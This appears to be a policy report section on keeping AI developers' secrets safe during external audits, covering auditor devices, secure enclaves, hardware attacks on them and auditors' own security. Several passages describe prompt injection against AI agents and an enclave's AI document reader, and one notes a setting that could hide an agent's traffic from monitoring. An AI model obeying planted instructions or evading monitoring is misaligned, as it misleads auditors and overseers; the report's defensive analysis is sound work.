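An auditor can use a device to copy something on purpose. An outsider who has broken into the device can use its microphone, camera or storage without the auditor knowing. The device may also upload data by default because of how its owner or manufacturer set it up. The table shows these three risks for seven common devices. The column on default uploads and the row on camera glasses are inferred from what such products can do, not from records of actual leaks.

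| Device | Deliberate copying | Break-in by an outsider | Upload by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | Photographs screens, records speech | Turns on the microphone or camera | Backs up photos and recordings |
| Smart watch | Records speech, stores short notes | Gets in through the wireless link | Syncs recordings to a phone |
| Camera glasses | Photograph pages while the wearer reads | Takes over the camera | Send images to an online assistant |
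| Hearing aid | Little, unless it can record | Listens through the microphone | Shares data with a phone app |
| USB stick | Copies files in seconds | Plants malware on an offline computer | None |
| Headset | Little on its own | Pairs with it and listens | Feeds a call that an app transcribes |
| Personal laptop | Stores files and typed notes | Reads everything on it | Syncs folders to online storage |

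A confidentiality agreement may deter deliberate copying, but it doesn't protect against a break-in that an honest auditor hasn't noticed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a flaw in a Google protocol for Bluetooth accessories, found in late 2025, that let strangers connect to other people's audio devices and eavesdrop. They also cite eight Bluetooth flaws from 2017 that affected 5.3 billion devices. An attacker within range could take over a phone or computer without its owner doing anything.

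A USB stick can carry secrets out of the audit room, but one that an auditor brings in to load test questions could also infect the room's computers with malware. The security company ESET identified 17 families of malware that used USB devices to reach air-gapped networks over 15 years. Cables are also a risk, and one with a hidden chip costs as little as $180.

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) sorts portable electronics by capability. A calculator is low risk because it cannot record or transmit. A voice-only mobile phone is medium risk because someone can physically disable its dangerous features. Smartphones, cameras and anything with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth are high risk, which would include most smart watches and camera glasses. Inside the United States,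 officials may admit a medium- or high-risk device only after reducing its risk to low.

The U.S. Navy's *NAVADMIN 169/23* (2023) is stricter. It bans from SCIFs any personal device that has a camera, microphone or modem, or that can store or send data, and it mentions fitness trackers and rings.

### A working procedure

A developer could combine the SCIF rules with RAND's measures as follows. Brackets show the level at which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce each measure.

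1. Before the visit, the auditor declares every device they plan to carry, including wearables and medical devices. The developer decides which may enter, and records their serial numbers. This step comes from SCIF practice.
2. At the door, the auditor leaves personal phones, laptops, wearables and USB sticks in a locker outside the room, and security staff screen for anything forgotten or hidden (ISL4).
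3. The developer issues a computer with an encrypted disk that it can wipe remotely (ISL2). Only company-managed devices may connect to systems that hold training secrets (ISL3).
4. The developer disables unused ports, bans removable storage apart from monitored exceptions, and restricts screenshots, printing and the clipboard (ISL3). There is no Wi-Fi in the room (ISL4).
5. The auditor writes in an issued notebook and locks it away when not using it (ISL3). Numbering the pages, which is an addition to RAND's list, would make a missing page easy to spot.
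6. On the way out, the auditor submits any notes for an exit check, and staff search for drives, printouts and photographs (ISL4).
7. When the audit ends, staff shred the paper and wipe the devices (ISL2). Digital copies expire automatically, so nobody has to remember to delete them (ISL4).

The order of these measures leaves a gap at ISL3. At that level, a personal phone may not connect to the research systems, but RAND does not require people to leave it outside until ISL4. An ISL3 developer could block every port on the issued computer and still let the auditor bring in a phone that can photograph the screen. Adding phone lockers at ISL3 would cost little, at least for the rooms where auditors work.

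Some auditors don't need the whole procedure. Gomez and colleagues suggest that generalists who read policies and governance documents could use the company's ordinary systems, while technical evaluators work in a closed environment. Devices should be allowed into a secure area only if they are needed there. CNSS's *Use of Mobile Devices within Secure Spaces* (2017), a US directive for secure spaces other than SCIFs, requires agencies to document a mission need before admitting any mobile device, even a government-managed one.

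Rules about notes should cover what the auditor writes as well as where. An auditor who finds test questions in the training data could record the name of the log, the line number and the conclusion, without copying the surrounding recipe. This is a suggestion rather than a published rule. Such notes would be quicker to check at the exit and of little value to a thief. A complete ban on notes would be worse for the audit, because people misremember figures and mix up documents.

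The Illinois Act lets a developer forbid its auditor to retain material, but the auditor needs its notes as evidence if someone later disputes the findings. One possible compromise is to leave the notes at the developer's premises until an agreed date, in a sealed container with two locks so that neither side can open it alone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues already recommend two-person access for the most sensitive secrets at ISL4.

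### How a rule about notes moved a leak

In September 2022, a colleague saw Jack Teixeira, an airman in the U.S. Air National Guard, copying intelligence onto a post-it note. According to an investigation by the U.S. Air Force (2023), someone confronted him and told him to shred the note, but nobody checked what he had written or whether he destroyed it. His superiors then ordered him to stop taking notes on classified information.

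PBS's *Pentagon plans to protect classified information with tighter controls after documents leak* reports that Teixeira started by typing documents out. Investigators later found that he had worried about taking notes at work, so he took documents home, photographed them and posted the pictures online, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023).

Paying attention to his notes did not stop the leak, and photographs of complete documents do more damage than a few copied lines. An audit room with strict rules about notebooks would have the same weakness if people could walk out with printouts. The case is also a good reason to have a witness when staff shred an auditor's notes.

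After the leak, the Department of Defense (2023) told its components that their new measures might include more inspections of people entering and leaving SCIFs. PBS reports that the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, also called for systems to detect electronic devices inside the rooms.

### Searching people or trusting them

The Navy's order requires random searches of personal belongings at entry and exit. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend occasional spot checks of desks and devices at ISL3. At ISL4 they add exit screening, such as bag and clothing searches or walk-through detectors.

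A radio-signal detector will not find a phone that is switched off, and a metal detector will not find a folded sheet of paper. A physical search can find both, but the person searching an independent auditor may read the auditor's findings, a problem that does not arise when searching an employee. The parties could agree that staff will look only for devices and unapproved paper, and that notes that have passed the exit check will travel in a sealed envelope.

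The auditor should also be careful about what they sign. When US agencies allow riskier devices into a SCIF, the owner must accept that the government may seize the device and examine it forensically. An auditor's phone may hold another developer's secrets or messages from a whistleblower, so leaving it in the locker is much safer than bringing it in under such an agreement.

Enforcement mostly relies on people following the rules when nobody is looking. The Navy treats an unauthorised device as a security incident, and the person responsible can lose access. If a developer copied this rule unchanged, forgetting to remove a fitness ring could end an audit, which might benefit a developer that expects unfavourable findings. The contract could instead require an auditor who promptly reports an honest mistake to hand over the device for an agreed check, but let them continue working.

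Some people need to be reachable all day. Fox News' *Pentagon defends Secretary Pete Hegseth over ‘endangered mission’* reports that officials installed a system that let the US defence secretary see and operate his personal phone from inside his secure suite while the phone stayed outside. A similar arrangement would keep an auditor's camera and microphone out of the room, but the auditor could still type what they had just read into the phone. A landline, or a colleague outside who takes messages, would be safer for most audits.

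### Medical devices

An auditor with a medical implant cannot leave it in a locker with their other devices. In *An Invisible Insider Threat*, Chen, O'Donnell and colleagues (2020) warned that implants such as pacemakers and insulin pumps could now store, process and transmit data, and that security rules had not kept up.

The US intelligence agencies' policy is to allow electronic medical devices wherever they can. *Electronic Medical Devices*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires users to get approval before first taking a device into a SCIF. At least two officials review the request, one from security and one who understands accessibility. They must answer within 30 days, or faster if the case is urgent. Approval normally lasts at least a year. A refusal must come with reasons that a non-expert can understand, and the user can appeal once, to someone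 from an office that was not involved in the first decision.

Other bodies have been stricter. The Navy's 2023 order calls for a physician's orders, whereas the directive generally requires no medical note for approved over-the-counter devices. Sandia National Laboratories' *Medically Necessary Devices* bars from its restricted areas any medical device that can record or transmit audio or video, unless the user can disable that function. It also bars optional accessories. A user might therefore be able to bring in a hearing aid with its transmitter off but have to leave the phone that controls it outside. As of April 2026, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still listed the medical-device directive, with a notice that all such policies were under review.

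The 30-day limit is too long for many audits. METR's assessment at Anthropic took three weeks, and the investigation at OpenAI took six days. A developer should start the review when the audit organisation names its team, and keep a list of device models it has already approved. It should also limit who sees the medical details, as the directive requires of agencies, since auditors should not have to disclose health information to the managers they are auditing.

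### Personal AI agents and meeting recorders

An auditor's own AI assistant can leak notes that have already passed the exit check. Some assistants are personal agents that can read their user's email and files and send messages on the user's behalf. The audit risks described here are inferences from what these agents can do.

Suppose a reviewer approves a page of notes for the audit team, and an auditor saves it in a folder that a personal agent can read. The auditor later asks the agent to draft a progress update, and the agent quotes the notes in an email to someone outside the team. Even if the agent sends no email, the company that runs it may receive the notes to process them. If the agent keeps a memory of past work, a detail could also resurface months later, when the auditor is working for a competitor.

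An attacker could use the same access through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that an AI system will read so that it follows the attacker rather than its user. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how researchers used this method in 2025 against GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, to extract source code and access keys from private repositories. An email with hidden instructions might work similarly on an agent that reads an auditor's inbox.

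Meeting recorders matter most in broad audits, which include staff interviews. If an app on anyone's phone or laptop transcribes an interview, an engineer's hour-long explanation of a training run becomes a searchable document on another company's servers. Some participants may not realise the recorder is on, especially if it automatically joins every call in a calendar.

Some measures in RAND's scale already limit parts of this problem. At ISL2, staff may not send sensitive training secrets through personal email or unmanaged messaging apps. At ISL3, file labels can block copying to unapproved online storage, but only while the files are on systems that enforce the labels. At ISL4, developers working with sensitive secrets may not use coding assistants that send data to an outside company.

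Extending these rules to personal agents and recorders would be sensible. The declaration before the visit should then cover software and connected accounts as well as hardware. Approved notes should go only to accounts that no personal agent can read, even on the audit organisation's own laptops. For interviews, the simplest rule is to ban recorders and have one person take notes. If the auditor needs an exact record, the developer could supply a recorder and keep the file on its own systems, but employees might then be less willing to criticise the company.

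### What the auditor remembers

None of these rules limits what an auditor can memorise. How much an auditor retains depends on their expertise, their time with the material and whether they are trying to memorise it, so a single percentage would be misleading. It is more useful to ask how little information a thief would need.

If the value of a training recipe lay in 20 unusual settings, an auditor who memorised two a day and wrote them down each evening at a hotel would have all 20 after ten working days. These numbers are illustrative, but memorising two settings a day is not hard. It would be even easier for a specialist, who already knows the standard recipe and only has to remember the differences.

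A summary in someone's own words can also carry sensitive information from one device to another without a file transfer. In March 2025, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, sent details of planned air strikes in Yemen to a group chat from his personal phone. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) found that some of the details matched information in a classified email he had received the day before. Hegseth said he had written an unclassified summary, using details he had the authority to declassify.

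Fewer auditors need to see a secret if the others can work from a summary. In a hypothetical case that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use to illustrate ISL3, a researcher needs to know how a training recipe's efficiency depends on the data. A colleague with access to the recipe writes her a summary that leaves out the techniques and settings. An audit team could do the same, as long as at least one auditor checks the summary against the original. Within the team, only those who read the original could then leak the recipe.

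Leaks are harder to trace with auditors than with employees. At ISL4, a developer puts a hidden marker in each person's copy of a document, but the marker is lost if someone repeats the contents from memory. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore also propose "canary traps", in which different people receive slightly different versions of a secret. A false setting, for example, would still be there when the secret was repeated from memory. But a developer could not use canary traps on an auditor without falsifying the evidence that the auditor came to check.

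At ISL5, people may discuss the protected secrets only inside approved areas, and this rule also covers private conversations. Searching auditors at the door cannot enforce it once they have left.

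## Sealed computation and AI readers

In sealed computation, the secret goes into a protected computer, an agreed program works on it there, and the auditor receives only the answer. The auditor never sees the secret, so they cannot leak it. The standard example is the millionaires' problem, in which two people want to know who is richer without revealing how much they own. Each sends a bank balance to a computer that compares the figures, reports who is richer and deletes everything.

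An audit can run inside a secure enclave, a hardware-protected area of a processor meant to keep data hidden even from the machine's operator. The developer sends in a model, and the auditor sends in test questions. The aim is to keep each side's material secret from the other. A remote interface cannot do this because the developer's servers receive the auditor's questions in readable form. Test questions often leak into training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong signs of this in roughly half of 31 models.

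### What attestation proves

An enclave has to stop the operator reading the data, and it has to prove to people elsewhere which software will handle that data.

The processor creates a new key each time an enclave starts and uses it to encrypt the enclave's memory. The key stays inside the chip, so an operator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.

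The proof is called attestation. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which uses them to derive a signing key. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone recognise a genuine signature. As the enclave starts, the chip computes a short code, called a fingerprint, for each layer of software. The fingerprint changes if anyone alters a single character of that software. The chip then signs a report containing the fingerprints, and the auditor checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the expected ones. The auditor also supplies a random number that must appear in the report, so the operator cannot pass off an old report as a new one.

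A matching fingerprint is of little use unless the auditor knows what the software does. Ideally the code is public, and anyone can rebuild it and get the same fingerprint. The lowest layers, which run the chip itself, are the manufacturer's secret, so both sides have to trust the manufacturer for those. The software must also have no way to send data out or let an administrator log in.

### An evaluation step by step

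Trask and colleagues set out a procedure that uses PySyft, a program from the non-profit organisation OpenMined:

1. The developer gathers the model and the code that runs it, the auditor gathers the test questions and the grading code, and they agree to work together.
2. One of them rents and starts an enclave. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each side separately requests an attestation report and checks it.
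4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model and the test to develop against.
5. Each side uploads its code and its secret through an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
6. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it. Nothing runs until both have approved.
7. The enclave runs the code and sends the result to whoever they agreed should have it. It then shuts down.

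The sixth step is awkward because the code that runs a model can also be secret, since it shows how the developer built the model. Trask and colleagues propose letting the developer black out parts of the code while a tool checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The auditor cannot read those parts but knows they cannot leak the questions. An auditor can hide a grading method in the same way.

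An enclave releases any output the approved code specifies, so a careless approval could still leak the weights. With carefully reviewed code, an enclave could solve a problem with remote interfaces, where the weights can be reconstructed from activations released over several requests. In the lie-detection audit, the enclave could compute the activations, train the detector and release only its score. The trials so far have not attempted this.

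The procedure's seven steps also don't show the auditor which model they tested. Attestation covers the software but not the model, which is loaded afterwards as data, so a developer could upload a safer version than the one it sells. To rule this out, the auditor would need a fingerprint of the weights in the enclave and a trustworthy way to compare it with the model in public use.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

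OpenMined ran the first pilot in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe it in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* as the first practical test across two organisations of the enclave in NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) of the kind that runs most large AI models. GPT-2, a public model from 2019 with at most 1.5 billion weights, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of the biology dataset CAMEL-bio stood in for the Institute's confidential tests, so neither side risked a real secret.

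With everyone on one call, the participants took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write, approve and run the evaluation. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. The participants spent the rest reaching agreement. The researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which did not matter for GPT-2 but would for an unreleased model. The pilot showed that two organisations could carry out the procedure together, but on a model roughly a thousandth the size of the largest current ones.

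A larger trial followed in 2026, with real secrets on both sides. As Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, outside evaluators tested a Gemini Flash-Lite model, one of Google DeepMind's smaller commercial models, inside an enclave in Google's cloud. One evaluator was AVERI, a non-profit institute led by Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. It used questions about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards from the AILuminate safety test, drawn from a reserve set that no model had processed. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own private questions.

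According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers from its run. AVERI gave Google a confidential report and took no payment. Nobody published a score, so the trial shows outsiders how the method works but not how safe the model is.

Trask and colleagues report several ways the trial fell short of their design. Gemini depended on proprietary components that would have taken too much engineering to replace, so AVERI could not inspect all the code, and the approved list did not cover all of it. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same fingerprint. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. Google also owned the model and ran the data centre, so AVERI was relying on the company under test at nearly every point. The arrangement was still safer than an ordinary interface,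 because Google would have had to tamper with the system deliberately to read the questions, rather than just look at a log.

The trial fitted on one H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The 1,000-gigabyte model from the earlier examples would need at least 13 such GPUs, not counting the memory it uses while running. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation can encrypt the links between GPUs in one server. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) describes enclaves of up to eight GPUs but leaves links between servers to future work. Larger clusters may bring new leaks, and Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of traffic between GPUs could reveal proprietary details of a model.

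Speed is a smaller worry. Trask and colleagues cite NVIDIA's measurements to put the slowdown below 5%, although *The Serialized Bridge* notes that work that moves a lot of data in and out of the GPU slows down more. Legal agreements and code review account for most of the cost.

### Attacks on the hardware

Since 2025, researchers have broken the enclaves in both Intel's and AMD's server processors. Google's trial used Intel's enclave technology, TDX, and the 2024 pilot used AMD's, SEV-SNP. There are no reports of an attack on either trial.

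| Attack | Disclosed | What the attacker needs | What the researchers achieved | Makers' reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Physical access and under $1,000 of equipment | Stole Intel attestation keys and forged reports; extracted keys from an AMD enclave | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | Control of the server's start-up software, but no physical access | Read and changed protected memory on AMD servers; forged reports | AMD listed firmware updates |
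| DDRop | September 2026 | Control of the server's software, one short visit and $159 of parts | Read protected memory and forged reports on Intel servers; more limited results on AMD | Intel and AMD: out of scope |

Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for this kind of physical attack at around $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) carried it out with second-hand parts and tools that a hobbyist could use. They used a stolen Intel key to make an unprotected machine pass as an enclave. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a report from a different computer, while the work ran unprotected. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD intended to issue mitigations.

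The Fabricked attack required no physical access, which makes it a concern for anyone using a remote cloud, but AMD could fix the flaw. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the attack succeeded every time. An auditor can guard against it by rejecting attestation reports from chips with outdated firmware.

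DDRop is harder to repair. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that there is no simple software patch. The underlying weakness comes from a choice the makers made so that they could protect more memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel weakened its memory encryption when it raised the limit for an enclave from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) say in *DDRop* that the attacker can install the device in minutes and do everything else through software. Their $159 figure excludes the cost of research and assembly.

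At these prices, even the amateurs in RAND's lowest class of attackers could afford the parts. The obstacle is physical access to the server, which a developer already has when it hosts its own audit.

Intel and AMD call physical attacks out of scope because, as *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains, the design assumes that the company housing the machine might misuse its control of the software but will not tamper with the hardware. That is reasonable for an ordinary cloud provider, which has little to gain from one customer's data and a lot to lose if caught. But a developer under audit might benefit from reading the questions or improving the answers, and it already controls the software and can open the server's case in private. If it forged the attestation report, the auditor would see nothing wrong.

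An auditor may be connected to a different machine from the one they checked. Attestation identifies the software a machine runs but doesn't show where the machine is. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, summarised in SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), found that an attacker can divert a connection to a compromised machine after the user has verified a genuine one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

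Whoever hosts the enclave puts the other side's secrets at risk. If the developer hosts it, the weights are about as safe as they were before the audit, but the secrecy of the auditor's questions and the reliability of the result depend on the hardware. If the auditor hosts it, the weights are exposed. A neutral cloud is the natural compromise, but De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that someone could still gain access through a rogue technician, tampering during delivery or a government order.

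Hosting at the developer's premises is probably the better choice for the most valuable models, because an auditor can write new questions if the old ones leak, but a developer cannot recall stolen weights. The auditor should then use each set of questions only once and inspect the server before and after the run. Other measures try to establish where the machine is. Chuang and colleagues report that some users now check that a chip is in a secure data centre, or accept only listed chips. *TEE Anchor* (2026) calls it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix and proposes that an organisation vouch for particular machines. That organisation could not be the developer. None of these checks stops equipment from giving off electromagnetic signals.

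### An AI model that reads the documents

Much of an audit concerns records rather than model behaviour, and an enclave can handle records too. The developer loads confidential documents into the enclave, where a language model reads them and answers the auditor's questions. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest using AI to summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share directly.

A summary can carry a lot of secrets, so a stricter version allows only answers from a fixed list. The two sides first agree on the model, the exact wording of each question, the permitted answers and the documents to load. To check the claim that the developer tested its assistant's honesty before release, they might ask "Do the logs show that the honesty test ran on the released version before the release date?" and permit the answers "yes", "no" and "cannot tell". The AI reader goes through the logs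 inside the enclave, where it can write without restriction. A short conventional program then releases the reader's final output if it is one of the three answers, and otherwise releases nothing. When the run ends, the enclave deletes the logs and the reader's working notes.

A simpler version doesn't use the enclave. MINT Research reports that Apollo Research has suggested pilots in which the evaluator writes grading instructions for an AI model and the developer runs them on its own training records. This is much easier to set up, but the auditor has to trust the developer to run the instructions honestly.

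### How much twenty answers can reveal

Suppose the auditor may ask 20 questions, each answered only yes or no. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sets of answers, so the answers carry at most 20 bits. The 5,000-character training recipe from the first section takes up 40,000 bits, so copying it at 20 bits per audit would take 2,000 audits. Allowing "cannot tell" as a third answer raises the limit to just under 32 bits. A 2,000-character summary could hold up to 16,000 bits.

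The limit restricts the amount of information but not its value. For example, if a rival is about to spend months finding out which of two training methods works better, the one-bit answer to "Did the final training run use the first method?" could save it the whole experiment.

Questions that are harmless individually can also reveal a secret when combined. Under the Illinois Act, an auditor has good reason to ask whether a model's training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If the auditor can repeat the question with new thresholds, each answer can halve the remaining range, and 20 answers will place the figure in one of about a million narrow bands. If the auditor must choose all 20 thresholds before seeing any answers, the answers can only place the figure in one of 21 bands.

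The developer should review the questions as a set before the first answer comes out, and keep a running count of them across audits. Questions about whether the company followed a rule are usually safer than questions about how it built something. For example, a competitor would learn almost nothing from a "yes" to the question about the honesty test.

### Deceiving the reader

The developer supplies the documents and wants a favourable answer, so it has a motive for prompt injection. It could bury a sentence in a log that tells the AI reader to answer "yes". The fixed list of permitted answers doesn't prevent this, because "yes" is on the list even when it is false.

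Two features of the scheme make this worse. Both sides need to examine the reader, so it will normally be a model with public weights. The developer can therefore practise the trick on its own copy until it works. The auditor cannot check for suspicious sentences, because the enclave is meant to keep the documents hidden.

The enclave could choose among several models at random when it starts, so an injection would have to fool all of them. The auditor could add a filter that the developer has never seen and cannot practise against, provided the filter can only block a document or let it through. Someone from the audit team could also read a random sample of the documents in a controlled room. That exposes a few secrets to one person, but it is the only one of these checks that doesn't depend on more software.

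The AI reader can also simply get answers wrong. If it answers each question correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all 20 right only about 36% of the time. Auditors can measure the error rate by mixing in invented documents for which they know the correct answers. If the reader wrongly answers "no", the developer could load more records into the enclave and have it run the same question again, without showing those records to anyone.

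The AI reader also sees only the files the developer loads. If an incident report is missing, the reader will correctly report that the files contain no incident. Attestation cannot detect this, because the software ran as agreed. Somebody has to work on site to find out where the company keeps its records and confirm that the enclave receives all of them.

### Questions nobody thought to ask

Fixed questions suit an auditor who already knows what to look for. METR's evaluator discovered that one configuration setting could hide an agent's traffic from Anthropic's monitoring, though nobody had put that setting on a list of questions. An auditor reading documents can notice an odd phrase, ask an engineer about it and change direction. With a sealed reader, the developer must approve a new question for each change of direction, and the auditor has to think of that question without having seen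 the phrase.

It helps a little to include "something else in these files needs a human to look at it" among the permitted answers. The AI reader can then at least raise an alarm, though somebody still has to read the files. It would make sense for auditors to go in first, under the room and device rules already described, and work out which questions matter. The enclave could then rerun those questions every week or month, and the auditors would need to return only to check the connections and look for new problems.

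## Security inside the audit organisation

Auditors keep some of a developer's secrets on their own computers. When they test a model through a remote interface, those computers hold login keys, the model's answers, draft findings and emails about the launch date. Only the auditor's own security protects this material.

An audit organisation may be a more valuable target for thieves than any one of its clients. METR has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a break-in at METR could expose two competitors at once. Auditors probably also have less money for security than developers, since some are non-profits. Yet they may face attacks from the same state agencies, which can spend millions of dollars on one operation.

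Attackers have already reached an AI developer through its suppliers. Tom's Hardware traces outsiders' access to Claude Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model, to a breach at Mercor, a contractor that handles data for several model companies. That breach began with one at LiteLLM, a software supplier. The LiteLLM breach allegedly resulted from fake security credentials provided by another company, Delve. An auditor could be in the same position as Mercor, though Mercor was not Anthropic's auditor.

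### One secret inside METR

METR has published a description of how it protects confidential information, accurate as of 17 February 2026. If it were testing a model that a developer planned to launch in a month, for example, both rivals and investors would want to know the launch date.

METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to siloed within the organisation. A model's launch date, its capabilities and the developer's name belong at the most restricted level, and only the researchers directly involved may know them. The level appears as a prefix on Slack channels and documents, so staff don't have to remember it. Software stops them from sharing a document outside METR unless someone has explicitly marked it for sharing.

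The model then gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when both people in a conversation know which model it means, and they call its developer "playful-panda lab". This makes the codename a habit, so they are less likely to use the real name in front of someone who shouldn't know it.

For each evaluation, METR also creates a secret copy of its testing and analysis code that only the people on that project can open. Only they can query the model and read its answers. This also helps protect the codename, because a model may mention its maker.

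The launch date could still slip out in conversation. New staff therefore have one-to-one training in which a colleague plays someone asking awkward questions. Even a truthful denial can give information away. If three developers are about to launch models, and a METR employee denies working with two of them, the questioner may guess that METR is working with the third. The safest course is to give the same standard reply whether or not METR has access.

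The policy also tells staff not to say that no developer has a model close to doing a particular task, since they may know this only from unreleased models. They are still allowed to compare published results. Other risks on METR's list include meeting titles on the screens outside rooms, poor soundproofing, and forecasts on public prediction markets, where an employee's bet on a model's launch date could reveal the date.

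METR staff report possible lapses in a dedicated Slack channel. The organisation logs lapses and near misses, reviews what went wrong, and recognises people who handle secrets carefully. It doesn't say how many lapses have occurred, so outsiders cannot tell how well the system works.

### Login keys, approved devices and logs

Codenames and silos mainly prevent careless leaks, though they also limit what a thief can find. METR has separate controls against break-ins. The last column of the table is an inference, not part of METR's account.

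| What an attacker might try | METR's control | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Collect a password through a fake login page | Login only by FIDO2, which uses a cryptographic key that works only on the genuine site | The attacker steals a session after the user has logged in |
| Log in from another computer | Most services accept only approved devices | The attacker controls an approved laptop |
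| Run malware on a laptop | Lists of permitted applications and browser extensions; automatic updates | A permitted application contains malicious code |
| Use one researcher's account to read every project | Separate permission for each model's transcripts; a check on every request to a model | The attacker takes over an administrator's account |
| Go unnoticed | A central system collects logs and raises alerts; users must confirm new logins | Nobody responds in time |

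METR's administrators have dedicated accounts with Google's extra account protection. METR encrypts certain sensitive files so that only authorised computers can decrypt them, so Google stores these files but cannot read them. METR periodically reviews access to find permissions it should have removed when someone changed projects or left. Outside experts advise METR on security, and METR arranges security tests and audits at least once a year.

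### What the SOC 2 certificate covers

METR says these measures contributed to its SOC 2 Type I certification. SOC 2 is a standard report in which an independent accountant examines an organisation's controls over the data it handles. A Type I report gives the accountant's opinion on whether, as of a single date, the organisation's system was fairly described and its controls were suitably designed. A Type II report also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months.

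The certificate is therefore good evidence that METR had a sensible set of controls on one day, but not that staff followed them all year or that they would stop a capable attacker. SOC 2 always covers security, but confidentiality is an optional category, and METR doesn't say whether its report included it. The rest of the description is METR's own account.

METR does not place itself on RAND's scale. Its silos resemble the formal compartments that RAND introduces at ISL3. But it uses Slack and Google's online services, which do not meet ISL4's requirement for networks with no outside connection. A developer worried about state attackers should probably keep its training secrets off METR's computers and let METR's staff read them on site.

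### What developers can demand

Hurel and colleagues list controls for most of the main risks they identify. The table below leaves out the rows for safety bypass and weaponisation, which mostly concern harmful use of a model.

| Risk | Technical controls | Procedures | Contract terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Secure enclaves; environments that block exports; watermarked outputs | Session logs; staff screening; rules for storing and keeping transcripts | Protection of intellectual property; data destruction |
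| Capability reconstruction | Compartments; access limited to the agreed task | Need-to-know approval; review of query patterns | Non-compete clauses; a ban on logging data for distillation |
| Accidental exposure | Software that blocks data leaks; secure working environments | Security training; a plan for unexpected discoveries | Notice of incidents; joint security standards |
| Stolen logins | Multi-factor login; hardware keys; minimum permissions | Security training; monitoring for unusual activity | Breach notice; a check of the auditor's security before access |
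| Lingering access | Automatic expiry of credentials | Regular access checks; a checklist for closing accounts | Fixed end dates; a search for unused accounts |

The list has no entry for model manipulation, although that is one of the paper's seven risk categories. The closest is a recommendation, under safety bypass, to isolate fine-tuning from other systems.

Before giving access, the developer can check the auditor's security by asking questions like those answered in METR's description. But a developer that wants to avoid a critical auditor could set a standard that only large firms can afford to meet. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors and a non-profit body that could revoke accreditation. If developers accepted the security checks done for accreditation, an auditor would need to pass only once, and no developer could quietly set a stricter standard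 for a critic.

Credentials used during the audit should expire automatically. A thief who steals a key on the second day of a three-week assessment can use it for almost three months if it lasts 90 days, but for only a few hours if it expires every evening.

Short-lived keys help only if a thief cannot renew them. In August 2025, Google reported that attackers had stolen tokens from Drift, an AI chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce customer records. Some were refresh tokens, which a program uses to get new access without anyone logging in again. Hurel and colleagues report that the attackers copied large volumes of customer data and searched it for more passwords and keys. An auditor's refresh tokens should therefore expire too, and the developer should be able to cancel them at once.

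**After the audit.** An unused account is risky because its owner is unlikely to notice someone else using it. The closing checklist should cover shared folders and chat channels as well as access to the model. Hurel and colleagues cite an Anthropic contractor that left a folder open to anyone. The folder contained guidance on which websites to use when fine-tuning Anthropic's AI, but there was no evidence of malicious use.

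Destroying data conflicts with the auditor's need to keep evidence, and deleted files may survive in backups. The contract should specify which files the auditor must delete, by when, and who will hold the evidence. The developer will still have to trust the auditor to some extent, because nobody can prove that no copy remains.

After a breach, the auditor should promptly tell each affected developer. An auditor with several clients has to do this without revealing one client's secrets to another, so it needs records of which files belong to which client.

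Secrets can also leave an audit organisation through legal proceedings. A federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report that a security consultant had prepared for it about a data breach. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators agree to notify the developer of any such demand, unless the law forbids it, and to ask the court to keep the material confidential.

### When responsibility is shared

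The full RUSI table has 21 sets of controls, three in each of its seven rows. Hurel and colleagues make the developer solely responsible for eight sets, the developer and auditor jointly responsible for the other 13, and the auditor solely responsible for none. This does not match how the work is done, because only METR can decide which applications run on METR's laptops.

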